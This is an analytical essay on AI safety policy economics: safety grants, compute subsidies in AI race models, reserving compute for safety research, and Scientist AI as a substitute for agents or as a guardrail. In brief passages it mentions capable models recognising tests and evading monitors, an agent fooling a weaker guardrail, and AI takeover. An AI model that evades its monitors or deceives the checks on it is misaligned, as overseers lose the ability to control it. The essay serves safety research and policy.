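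More than 800 applicants from 42 countries applied to the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. The institute invited 101 of them to submit full proposals and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five questions for the first stage: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it. Shortlisted applicants then spent about four weeks improving their plans with one of the institute's experts before a separate panel assessed the proposals. Each funder could also apply its own criteria.

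None of the five questions is about whether the research would happen without the grant, or whether it might make AI more capable. The preference for new ideas probably screens out some work that companies would do anyway, but companies can also apply, and they may propose new ideas they would have pursued without the grant. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, its smaller Challenge Fund, which is open only to academic institutions and nonprofits, does ask for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding".

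The projects the institute highlighted look fairly good on additionality. In one, LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build an AI that is safe by design. Safety by design is one of the areas Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect. (Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board.) In another, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules, incentives and limits on memory could shape the behaviour of AI systems.

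The third highlighted project carries a clearer risk of capability spillover. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict, and so easier to steer towards safe behaviour. They will also test whether a related change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, AI companies will want it whether or not it makes models safer. The grant could still be justified, but a reviewer should weigh the spillover against the gain in safety, and the published first-stage criteria don't include this comparison.

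The AI Security Institute had planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026. By August it had closed applications, and the institute's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely that year, though other academic grants would follow. A funding gap most harms the research that companies have the least reason to take over.

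## Cheaper computing power for developers in a race

The clean-energy essay also recommended giving AI companies credits for computing power. A company can use extra computing power to make an AI system safer or more capable. Even if the government reserves the credits for safety, the company can move its own chips to capability work. Jensen and colleagues built their model to find out what racing developers would do with cheaper computing power. The answer depends mostly on how much harder it becomes to make an AI system safe as the system gets more powerful.

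### How the race works

Each developer in the model buys computing power and divides it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ). These inputs produce a level of performance, p, and a level of safety, s:

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how good the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β set how quickly returns diminish. If either exponent is 0.5, the developer needs four times as much computing power to double the result for that kind of work. Safety, s, is the odds of not causing a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

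θ is the strength of the trade-off between performance and safety, and so sets the size of the alignment tax. For the same safety work, doubling performance halves safety when θ is 1, leaves it unchanged when θ is 0 and doubles it when θ is −1. A negative θ is possible where only safe systems sell.

The sign of θ may depend on where the extra performance comes from. Jensen and colleagues point out that a carmaker can improve a self-driving car's performance simply by letting it drive in cities as well as on motorways. They expect this to make safety more expensive.

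The developers compete for a single prize. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a developer with twice its rival's performance has a two-thirds chance of winning. A disaster destroys the prize and may impose a further loss on every developer. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, while in another version only the winner can.

### When dearer computing makes a race safer

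Putting the formula for performance into the formula for safety gives

s = (A/B^θ) × Xₛ^α × Xₚ^(−θβ)

Suppose computing gets cheaper and a developer buys c times as much of it for both purposes. Its safety then changes by a factor of

c^α × c^(−θβ) = c^(α − θβ)

Cheaper computing raises safety if θ is less than α/β and lowers it if θ is greater. For identical rivals, more expensive computing therefore makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

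Developers may also change how they divide their computing power when its price changes. Jensen and colleagues let each developer choose the best split and solved the model for many combinations of values. The rule held in every case, which they regard as a robust pattern rather than a mathematical proof.

When α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. The table shows an example with two identical developers who lose only the prize if there is a disaster. Each starts with a 90 percent chance of not causing a disaster, so the chance that at least one of them causes one is 19 percent. The price of computing then halves.

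| θ | Change in safety odds if both uses of computing double | Chance of disaster after developers adjust to the lower price |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | × 2 | 12% |
| 0 | × 1.41 | 15% |
| 1 | No change | 19% |
| 2 | × 0.71 | 22% |

When θ is 2, each developer more than doubles its safety computing and raises its performance computing by about 74 percent. Safety's share of computing rises from 25 to 30 percent, but disaster becomes more likely because the more powerful systems are much harder to make safe. A government therefore can't tell whether its subsidy worked by looking only at safety budgets.

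Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they got bigger, which suggests that cheaper computing might not reduce safety. But that study tested everyday harmlessness, and θ could be much higher for the risk of losing control of AI, since more capable models may be better at recognising tests and evading the people who monitor them.

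### Subsidies for a single developer

A government could instead make computing cheaper for one developer and leave its rivals paying the full price. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. The subsidised developer gets so far ahead that it need not worry about losing, and it spends its cheap computing on safety. Its rivals have almost no chance of winning, so they have little reason to take risks. The result requires that developers lose something beyond the prize in a disaster, which gives even those with little hope of winning a reason to be careful.

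The result also assumes that the prize has a fixed value. If developers want more powerful AI for its own sake, the leader may keep spending on performance after its rivals have given up. The model leaves out the danger from the leader's power, which was Nielsen's main worry about superintelligence. A government would also need an enormous budget to give one developer an unbeatable lead. Britain's Alignment Project, with £27 million spread over 60 grants, could not do so.

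A small subsidy can instead raise the risk, unless θ is low. The subsidised developer uses part of its extra computing power to improve performance, which makes its own system harder to make safe. Its rival is still close enough to win and may cut corners on safety to catch up. In a summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen writes that a small lead can be especially bad for safety.

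If the government can afford only a modest subsidy, the best recipient depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues give an example in which one developer gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same computing power, and a subsidy halves the price of that power for whichever developer receives it. When θ is fairly high, the government should subsidize the stronger developer, because a bigger lead eases some of the pressure on it. Subsidizing the weaker one would narrow the gap and make both more willing to take risks. When θ is very high, the government does best by giving no subsidy.

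When θ is low, developers give up little performance for safety, and it can be better to help the weaker one. The weaker developer then has less need to skimp on safety, and close competition doesn't make either developer very reckless. But if only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1.

When a government subsidizes the more careful of two developers, this often backfires. Suppose one developer considers a disaster twice as bad as its rival does. If the careful developer gets the subsidy, the careless one takes more risks to keep up, and the careful one may not be able to make up for the added risk. If the careless developer gets the subsidy instead, its lead lets it spend more on safety, while the careful one still won't take many risks to catch up. For many values in the model, the careless developer is therefore the better choice.

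A developer might also be more careful because it thinks safety is harder to achieve. In that case, a government should subsidise the careful developer if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. If their beliefs are closer together, or if any developer can cause a disaster, the careful one may again be the wrong one to subsidise.

These developers value safety only because a disaster would harm them. The argument doesn't apply to an organisation that cares about safety for its own sake and isn't trying to win the race. For example, subsidised computing for a university safety group wouldn't directly pressure a company to cut corners on safety.

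### What developers do with a safety breakthrough

A government could also fund research that makes safety easier to achieve. This looks like a better use of money than subsidising computing, but developers can respond by building more powerful systems. In the example with θ at 2, suppose a breakthrough doubles the safety each developer gets from the same work. If neither changed its behaviour, the chance of disaster would fall from 19 to 10 percent. But each now has a reason to use about a fifth less computing for safety and a quarter more for performance, so the chance falls only to 14 percent.

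Robert Trager, one of Jensen's co-authors, built another model of this trade-off with four colleagues. Modeling Cooperation, a group that helped turn the model into a web app, explains it with a curve showing the most safety available at each level of performance. A breakthrough raises the curve, so a developer can make its system safer without losing performance. The developer can instead trade some of that extra safety for more performance, and competition can push developers to trade all of it away.

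Total risk can rise in this model, but Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice. For that to happen, the breakthrough would have to work equally well at all levels of performance, and the rule that determines the winner would have to take a particular form.

If developers have already reached the limit of what they can build at a reasonable cost, they can't use a safety breakthrough to increase performance. The breakthrough then always reduces risk, unless it also helps researchers raise that limit. Careless developers are more likely to be at the limit because they haven't been holding back for safety. Safety research may therefore do the most good when developers care least about safety. If developers are already fairly cautious, small advances may encourage them to take more risk, and only a large advance is sure to help.

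Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reached a similar conclusion about hostile states racing for a new military technology. Each state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn more. A disaster that hits both states is worse for each than losing the race. They define the enmity between the states as the harm from losing divided by the harm from disaster.

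In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state tries to use it. One state begins with a lead. What they do depends on the risk from the most powerful version available to each:

- Above about 20 percent, neither state uses it, and both wait unless the one behind catches up.
- Between about 17 and 20 percent, they use it only if they are level.
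- Below about 17 percent, both use it immediately.

Under the model's equations, reducing that risk from 21 to 16 percent raises the overall chance of disaster from about 4 to about 17 percent. Even reducing it to 5 percent, the lowest value in the example, would leave the overall chance at about 5 percent.

The jumps are this large partly because the states have only a few versions to choose from, whereas a real developer could respond more gradually. The calculation also assumes that the states settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour available, which real rivals might not do.

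Once both states are using their most powerful technology at every stage, any further safety improvement lowers the overall risk. When enmity is high, they reach that point while the technology is more dangerous, because neither can bear to lose. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share partial safety results until the improvement is large. They also suggest making a weaker version of the technology safer so that states choose it over the stronger one, which would amount to subsidising a substitute.

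These results also complicate the advice to help the leader. If enmity is high and the state behind has a reasonable chance of winning with risky technology, it may gamble. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and has less reason to gamble, so a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. If the state behind has almost no chance, it gives up, which is safer still. A modest subsidy to the leader could therefore create the most dangerous situation, in which the rival is behind but still has a reasonable chance of winning by taking risks.

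### How people behave in a laboratory race

These models assume that developers calculate the best response to their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people play such a race for money. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and used 338 in the main analysis.

Players competed in pairs, each running an imaginary technology company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a prize worth £2, but the winner could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback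 rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Players chose unsafe development 58 percent of the time. Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more cautious than those facing 60 percent, and people who took more risks in a separate gambling task were no more likely to choose unsafe development. The findings about rivals and race position are weaker evidence because they come from analyses the researchers added afterwards.

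The clearest of these findings is that players copied each other. If a player had just made a safe choice, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the player's odds of choosing unsafe development in the next round by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise have chosen unsafe development half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is much weaker, and the paper's title overstates it. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.3, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant in an analysis that excluded players' first moves. After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafe development again.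 In a simpler analysis that didn't separate these situations, players who were behind showed no clear tendency to take more risks.

The experiment also roughly shows how people respond when risky development becomes safer. Players chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent, and 64 percent of the time when it was 10 percent. The danger from each unsafe choice fell to a sixth, while unsafe choices rose by only about 15 percent. On those averages, a winner's chance of a setback fell from about 33 percent to about 6 percent. By the break-even rule, the safer technology was a clear improvement.

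That comparison has weaknesses. The researchers recruited the 10 percent group later, and many more of its members were South African. In the experiment, the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would mostly hurt other people. Developers who ignored those people's losses would already be reckless, so they might respond even less when the risk fell.

### Gan's breakdown of the incentive to race

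How fast developers race depends on what they gain by finishing early. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates that gain into three parts. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three AI companies compete for a commercial prize, and all of them would lose everything they hope to earn in a catastrophe. Going more slowly gives each company time to learn more about safety before its AI becomes more dangerous.

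Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. The measure of danger is cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. For N companies, the required reduction is

r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

The first term, r, is the rate at which companies discount later profits, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month. The second term arises because each company counts only its own loss from the danger that its speed creates. With three companies, this adds 0.50 percent. The third term comes from the contest for the prize. It depends on κ, which measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π, the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, it adds 7.5 percent.

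A racing company therefore takes another month only if doing so reduces the hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points. If the companies chose a common pace to maximise their joint profits, they would take another month for a reduction of only 0.25 points, because a head start for one company is a loss for the others. They would take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent instead of 75 percent.

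These figures rest on assumptions rather than measurements of how real companies behave. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies put half their computing into capability research. Gan then chose the value of κ that makes the model produce that result. The 7.5 percent attributed to the contest is therefore what remains after accounting for impatience and uncounted losses.

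The contest's importance also depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common pace. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap. If the companies already count everyone's losses, removing it closes only 39 percent. The average of the two is 65 percent, which drops to 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

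Gan's most useful result for a safety subsidy is that faster racing cancels only part of the benefit of more productive safety research. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the companies kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the companies respond by raising the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. For larger improvements too, faster racing cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit. The subsidy would therefore still be worthwhile if it didn't cost too much.

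The risk falls much less if only one of the three companies slows to the common pace. The other two then reduce capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what all three would achieve by slowing down. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan expects such audits to also have a limited effect, reducing some risk without slowing the race, because each company still gains as much by getting ahead.

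If companies published every capability discovery immediately, they would have no reason to race, since nobody could get ahead. Gan finds that they would then slow to the common pace. In practice, companies would delay publication or keep some work secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

The risk also rises with the number of competitors, from 53 percent with two companies to 81 percent with four. A subsidy that keeps a struggling developer in the race could therefore be harmful even if that developer is as careful as the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that when the same resources are split among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed. The paper finds that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk from AGI once it arrives depends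 on whether the market is above or below a critical size. As with θ, a government would need to know which side of that threshold the market was on before making computing cheaper.

### Customers, new competitors and conditions

None of these models can show whether cheaper computing raises Q, the volume of use. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers can use computing only for performance and safety. Gan's racing companies serve customers, but their payoff leaves out the revenue. In reality, cheaper computing would also lower the cost of running AI models, and customers would probably use them more.

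More customer use could slow the race or speed it up. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats serving customers as a third use of the same chips, but models a single regulated company rather than a race. Gan cites one AI company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of computing costs went on something other than serving paying customers. If that company served more customers with its existing chips, it would have fewer left for research. Over time, the extra revenue could pay for more chips and a faster race.

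Jensen and colleagues also keep the number of developers fixed, so they can't show whether cheap computing would attract new ones. They assume that developers and the government know how productive each developer is and how strong the trade-off is. A real government would have to choose whom to subsidise without knowing either, and their results show how easily it could choose badly.

Their model lets a developer spend its subsidy as it likes. Jensen doesn't think changing prices alone is an especially promising way to improve safety, and considers a discount for developers that pass a safety audit probably much better. The model doesn't test this idea. Such a discount would give developers a direct reason to invest in safety only if the audit could distinguish a safer AI model from one that is just more capable. Many safety benchmarks can't do this.

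## Reserving computing power for safety research

Safety and capability can be complements in a finished AI model, because each makes the other more valuable to customers, but they compete for chips and staff inside the company that builds it. A chip that is testing whether a model deceives people can't train the next model at the same time, and a researcher who joins the safety team is unavailable to other teams.

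A subsidy adds resources, while a rule that reserves a share for safety takes them from other uses. Suppose a company has 100 chips and uses 5 for safety. If a government donates 10 more for safety work, the company can move its own 5 to other projects, leaving 10 chips for safety and raising the number for everything else from 95 to 100. If the government instead requires the company to use 15 of its original 100 chips for safety, 85 remain for everything else. The rule costs taxpayers little and can't speed up other work by freeing chips for it, but it leaves fewer chips for serving customers or for capability research.

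### The 20 percent pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) quotes the company as "dedicating 20% of the compute we’ve secured to date to this effort" over four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount of computing power rather than a share of what OpenAI would own later. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20 percent of today's amount is only 1.25 percent of what it has after four years. According to Quartz, one person familiar with the team said OpenAI also never made clear whether it meant, for example, 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent in each.

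The team never got close to 20 percent. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips. In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a second-hand summary of a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent. Nobody outside the company could check the promise while it was in force, and breaking it carried no penalty.

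In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes in the paper on allocating computing power. A third of a company's research computing power is less than a third of its total, because companies also use chips to serve customers. If research takes 55 percent of a company's computing power, a third of that is about 18 percent of the total, close to OpenAI's figure.

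### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They called this "pacing the frontier".

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* was one of the first detailed proposals for reserving computing power for safety research. It suggests that companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. The group is confident that such limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate coding, and would start with a trial that reserves 5 to 20 percent for safety. Its other options include a temporary pause,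 a ban on using models less than about nine months old for AI research, and a legal limit on each company's risk.

A later version of the plan limits capability research directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example in which capability research falls from 64 percent of a company's computing power to about 20 percent, while other research rises from 4 to 11 percent and the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting.

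Most of the freed chips in that example go to customers. Use could therefore grow to about 2.7 times what it would have been, and harm per use would have to fall by about 63 percent to keep everyday harm from rising. The plan slows the arrival of more dangerous models partly by selling more of the existing ones. The AI Futures Project may consider this a good trade because it is mainly trying to prevent a takeover.

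Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, emphasises time more than shares of computing power. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. It also argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. Amodei suggests, for example, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.

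Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that this is a very substantial delay when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though that is probably a slight underestimate. Both views can be right because the delay doesn't apply to Anthropic's other research (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026), so the company can give up weeks of its lead while general progress barely slows. Anthropic is also moving technical staff to safeguards, which a rule about chips alone would not require.

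By Lifland's estimate, the 60-to-90-day waiting period would do more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two months.

### State risk and step risk

None of these proposals settles who should give up computing power for safety. Gan's model addresses that question for a single company during the period between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. The company starts by using 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. With that split, the period lasts 18 months.

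Gan divides the danger into two kinds. State risk builds up for every month that a company spends at a given level of capability, because a model in use keeps getting chances to do harm. Step risk comes from each increase in capability, however long the increase takes. Together they give

monthly risk = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. At the starting split, safety research adds enough knowledge to halve the remaining risk about every eight months.

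Suppose state risk is 1 percentage point a month and the next step in capability adds 6 points. Taking the step over 6 months gives a total risk of about 12 points, and taking it over 12 months gives 18, so going slowly makes things worse if nobody learns anything. If the extra time lets safety researchers halve both risks, the 12-month total falls to 9.

### Taking chips from customers or from research

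If the chips for safety research come from those used to serve customers, capability research keeps its 50 percent and every new model arrives on the same date as before. The company learns more about safety by then, but customers get less service in the meantime.

If the chips come from capability research, new models arrive later. Halving capability research's share of chips would delay the end of the period by about four months. Safety knowledge would have more time to build up before each new level, but state risk would also accumulate for longer. Customers lose here too, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research frees up when the period ends.

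Gan compares taking chips from capability research with taking them from customers by how much risk each removes for the same loss of service. The result depends on how much of the company's computing power customers can use after the period ends. If they can use 95 percent, they lose a lot from a delay in finishing, so chips taken from research remove about a quarter less risk than chips taken from customers. If customers stay at 45 percent, they lose little from a delay, and chips taken from research remove about a third more risk. The two sources are equal at 63.5 percent. Extra computing power for safety should come from customers if their share is above that threshold, and from capability research as well if it is below.

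The threshold moves a lot when the assumptions change. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of the computing power, each percentage point taken from it causes less delay, and it is better to take the power from research, whatever customers can use later. If research starts with less than 42 percent, it is always better to take the power from customers. Real companies fall on both sides of the 64 percent limit. Estimates that Gan cites put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's computing costs in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's accounts for early 2026 show 73 percent going on something other than paying customers, which points towards slowing research, although that figure includes free users and the company's internal use.

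The threshold also rises as customers give up more, because they miss each additional chip more than the one before. A large safety programme should therefore take at least some of its chips from research.

### What the model gains from more safety research

In Gan's main comparison, customers give up 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the period, or about two months of average service. The gain depends heavily on when the company uses the chips.

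| Share of computing power for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5 percent throughout | 75% |
| 14.8 percent throughout | 58% |
| 25.8 percent at first, then 5 percent | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling in stages to 5 percent | 51% |

Customers lose the same amount under all three alternatives to the starting split, and none of them delays a new model. Early safety work reduces more risk for the same loss to customers, because it lowers all the risk still to come and because the company has fewer chips and weaker models then, so customers give up less. This is an argument against reserving a fixed share of computing power, such as 20 percent or a third. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the best version of the rule reduces it to 14 percent.

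The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable late in the period, when more capable AI can help with safety research. In Gan's baseline, safety research is equally productive throughout. Raising safety's share of computing power relative to customers' over time could make sense only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the period. Amodei's argument that researchers could learn little from earlier models suggests that productivity does rise, but nobody has measured by how much.

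The percentages come from assumptions. The 75 percent is the AI Futures Project's figure, which Gan's race model also uses. The group gave about 40 percent as an example of the risk with careful regulation. Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause and works out how productive safety research must be to achieve it. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as the model assumes, the extra months from slowing capability research would add more state risk than the extra knowledge removed.

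Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the period does. In one test where the danger continues past the period, a fixed rule with the same cost to customers leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99 percent.

Another assumption in the model is that state risk depends on how capable the AI is and how long it stays at that level, not on how much customers use it. Taking chips from customers would also reduce everyday harm, but the model doesn't include that benefit.

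### When safety work also advances capability

Gan then asks what happens if a regulator must choose a fixed split of computing power before knowing how safety research works. In ten of the 13 cases tested, safety work doesn't advance capability, and not knowing this beforehand raises the chance of catastrophe by less than 0.3 percentage points. In the other three, where it does, the regulator's lack of knowledge can raise that chance by 5.9 points, even with the same modest cost to customers and full use of the freed chips later.

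Surprisingly, the mistake leads the regulator to reserve too little computing power for safety. When safety work also improves AI models, customers recover some of the service they gave up, so the regulator could have reserved more. This follows from the regulator's assumed goals, which are to reduce risk while limiting lost service and delay. A government that wanted more time for its institutions to prepare would find the faster progress less welcome.

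Either kind of government would need to know which research has spillovers. Outsiders can detect large amounts of computing, and cloud providers can tell whether chips are training a model or running one, but distinguishing safety research from capability research is much harder. Companies themselves may not know which of their research is which. Anthropic relied on staff's best-effort labels to estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its research computing in one week of 2026.

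The AI Futures Project first proposed making companies publish the results of safety work done on the reserved chips, along with most of the code. A company that used the chips for capability research would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies would keep their best methods out of experiments they had to publish, which could make the safety research less relevant to their real models. The group therefore suggests starting the reserved share at about 5 percent, which is small enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capability research.

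Larsen and Dean would instead have companies log every job on their chips, publish the totals and let an outside auditor check them. On the proposal's website, they suggest a report every two weeks, including descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says don't advance capability (Dean and Larsen 2026). They think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, a company reporting 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent.

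Under the White House accord, AI companies are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These auditors are not being hired to check that companies reserve computing power for safety research, and Gan points out that the accord doesn't reserve any.

Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also makes models safer. This makes the cap harder to evade, but it puts some useful safety work under the cap. Training with human feedback would have counted, since it made OpenAI's models much better at following instructions. A company under the cap would have to choose between a method like that and training a stronger model. Research that improves no product, such as building deceptive models to study them, would not use up the company's allowance.

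## AI designs meant to replace general-purpose agents

Some alignment researchers would like an AI design that does the work of a general-purpose agent without whatever makes an agent dangerous, so that nobody has to restrain it. They compare this to renewable energy, which they think worked because it rests on a different physical principle from fossil fuel. Solar panels don't burn fuel, so they don't need a filter that has to catch more carbon as people use more energy, as coal does.

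Researchers have proposed at least three designs to replace general-purpose agents: an AI that predicts but has no goals, a collection of narrow AI services, and an AI whose output must come with a mathematical proof of safety. Each can replace frontier AI only where customers who now pay for an agent would accept it instead.

Customers who replace a general-purpose agent often lose staff time. Suppose an agent fixes a software fault in 200 steps. If a company switches to a system that only gives advice, an employee has to carry out every step. At 30 seconds a step and $60 an hour, the employee's time costs $100. A chemist who asks whether a compound is likely to be toxic loses almost nothing by switching, because the chemist only wanted an answer.

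### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing anything. In their view, an AI needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act before people could lose control of it, so removing any one of the three would prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and only report probabilities.

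One part of the system, the world model, writes theories of cause and effect that might explain the data. It gives each theory a weight in proportion to

P(data if the theory is true) × 2^(−L)

where L is the length of the theory in bits. If two theories explain the data equally well and one is 10 bits longer, the longer one gets about a thousandth of the weight.

The other part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories:

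P(answer) = Σ weight × P(answer if the theory is true)

with the weights scaled to add up to 1. Suppose someone asks whether a new chemical process will cause a leak. Theories with 70 percent of the weight put the chance at 1 percent, and the rest put it at 40 percent. The average is 12.7 percent. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training often leads a neural network to settle on one explanation that fits the data, in which case it might report 1 percent.

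The design separates the world model from the inference machine because describing how something works is usually much easier than answering questions about it. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page, but playing it well takes a large neural network. The world model might therefore need fairly little real data, and it could then generate practice examples for the inference machine.

The training is meant to produce a system without goals. Each question has one correct probability, given the theories, so a perfectly trained system cannot choose its answer to steer events. A forecast can still influence what it predicts, as when a poll changes how people vote. To avoid this, users could ask what would happen in a world where the system did not exist. The design also treats "someone wrote that the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is safe" as different claims, whereas a model that imitates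 text mainly learns what people write.

More computing power should bring Scientist AI's answers closer to the correct probabilities, so Bengio and colleagues expect it to become safer as it grows, while they expect agents to become more dangerous. If they are right, the design could keep up as AI systems grow, which a filter with a fixed capture rate can't do.

That condition is doubtful, because a real system would use neural networks that only approximate the correct answers. *AI and World Models* (2026) objects that nobody has a workable theory of such networks, so nobody can prove general results about either part of the system. Bengio and colleagues also concede that researchers have tried the methods for weighing theories only on short theories about particular subjects, and haven't yet shown that the methods work at the scale of frontier models.

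Scientists might well accept this design in place of an agent when they want to compare explanations or choose the next experiment. A company that wants software written and installed would not, because someone would still have to do that work. The company might also be tempted to turn the system into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly prompts it for what someone with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, and reports the result. Bengio and colleagues list this among the ways people could misuse their design. In the software example, this would save the company up to $100 per fault.

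Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, one of the Alignment Project's grantees, began work on Scientist AI in 2025 with about $30 million from donors. In July 2026, it announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero needed to train and test core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). Scientist AI was therefore still unfinished, and customers of frontier agents could not yet switch to it.

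### The same design as a guardrail

Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block it if that probability exceeded a set limit. With a limit of 5 percent, it would block the chemical process in the earlier example, while a system that had accepted only the optimistic theory would allow it.

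As a guardrail, Scientist AI complements agents, and Bengio and colleagues say it could enable their safe deployment. A company that pays an employee to approve an agent's actions could use the guardrail instead and let the agent do more. The guardrail would be expensive because it has to be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent could fool it. If checking an action took as much computing as choosing it, the guardrail would double the cost of running the agent. That could still be cheaper than human review. If the agent in the software example used $10 of computing, the guardrail would add another $10, while an employee who spent 30 seconds checking each step would cost $100.

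Extra use doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of a guardrail. By the break-even rule, a guardrail that prevented 80 percent of the harm would allow use to grow fivefold before total harm exceeded its original level. But for a funder who wants a substitute, the complement comes first. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to make a guardrail by giving an existing frontier model extra training. Their long-term plan is to train a safer version from scratch, so that it doesn't inherit a frontier model's tendencies.

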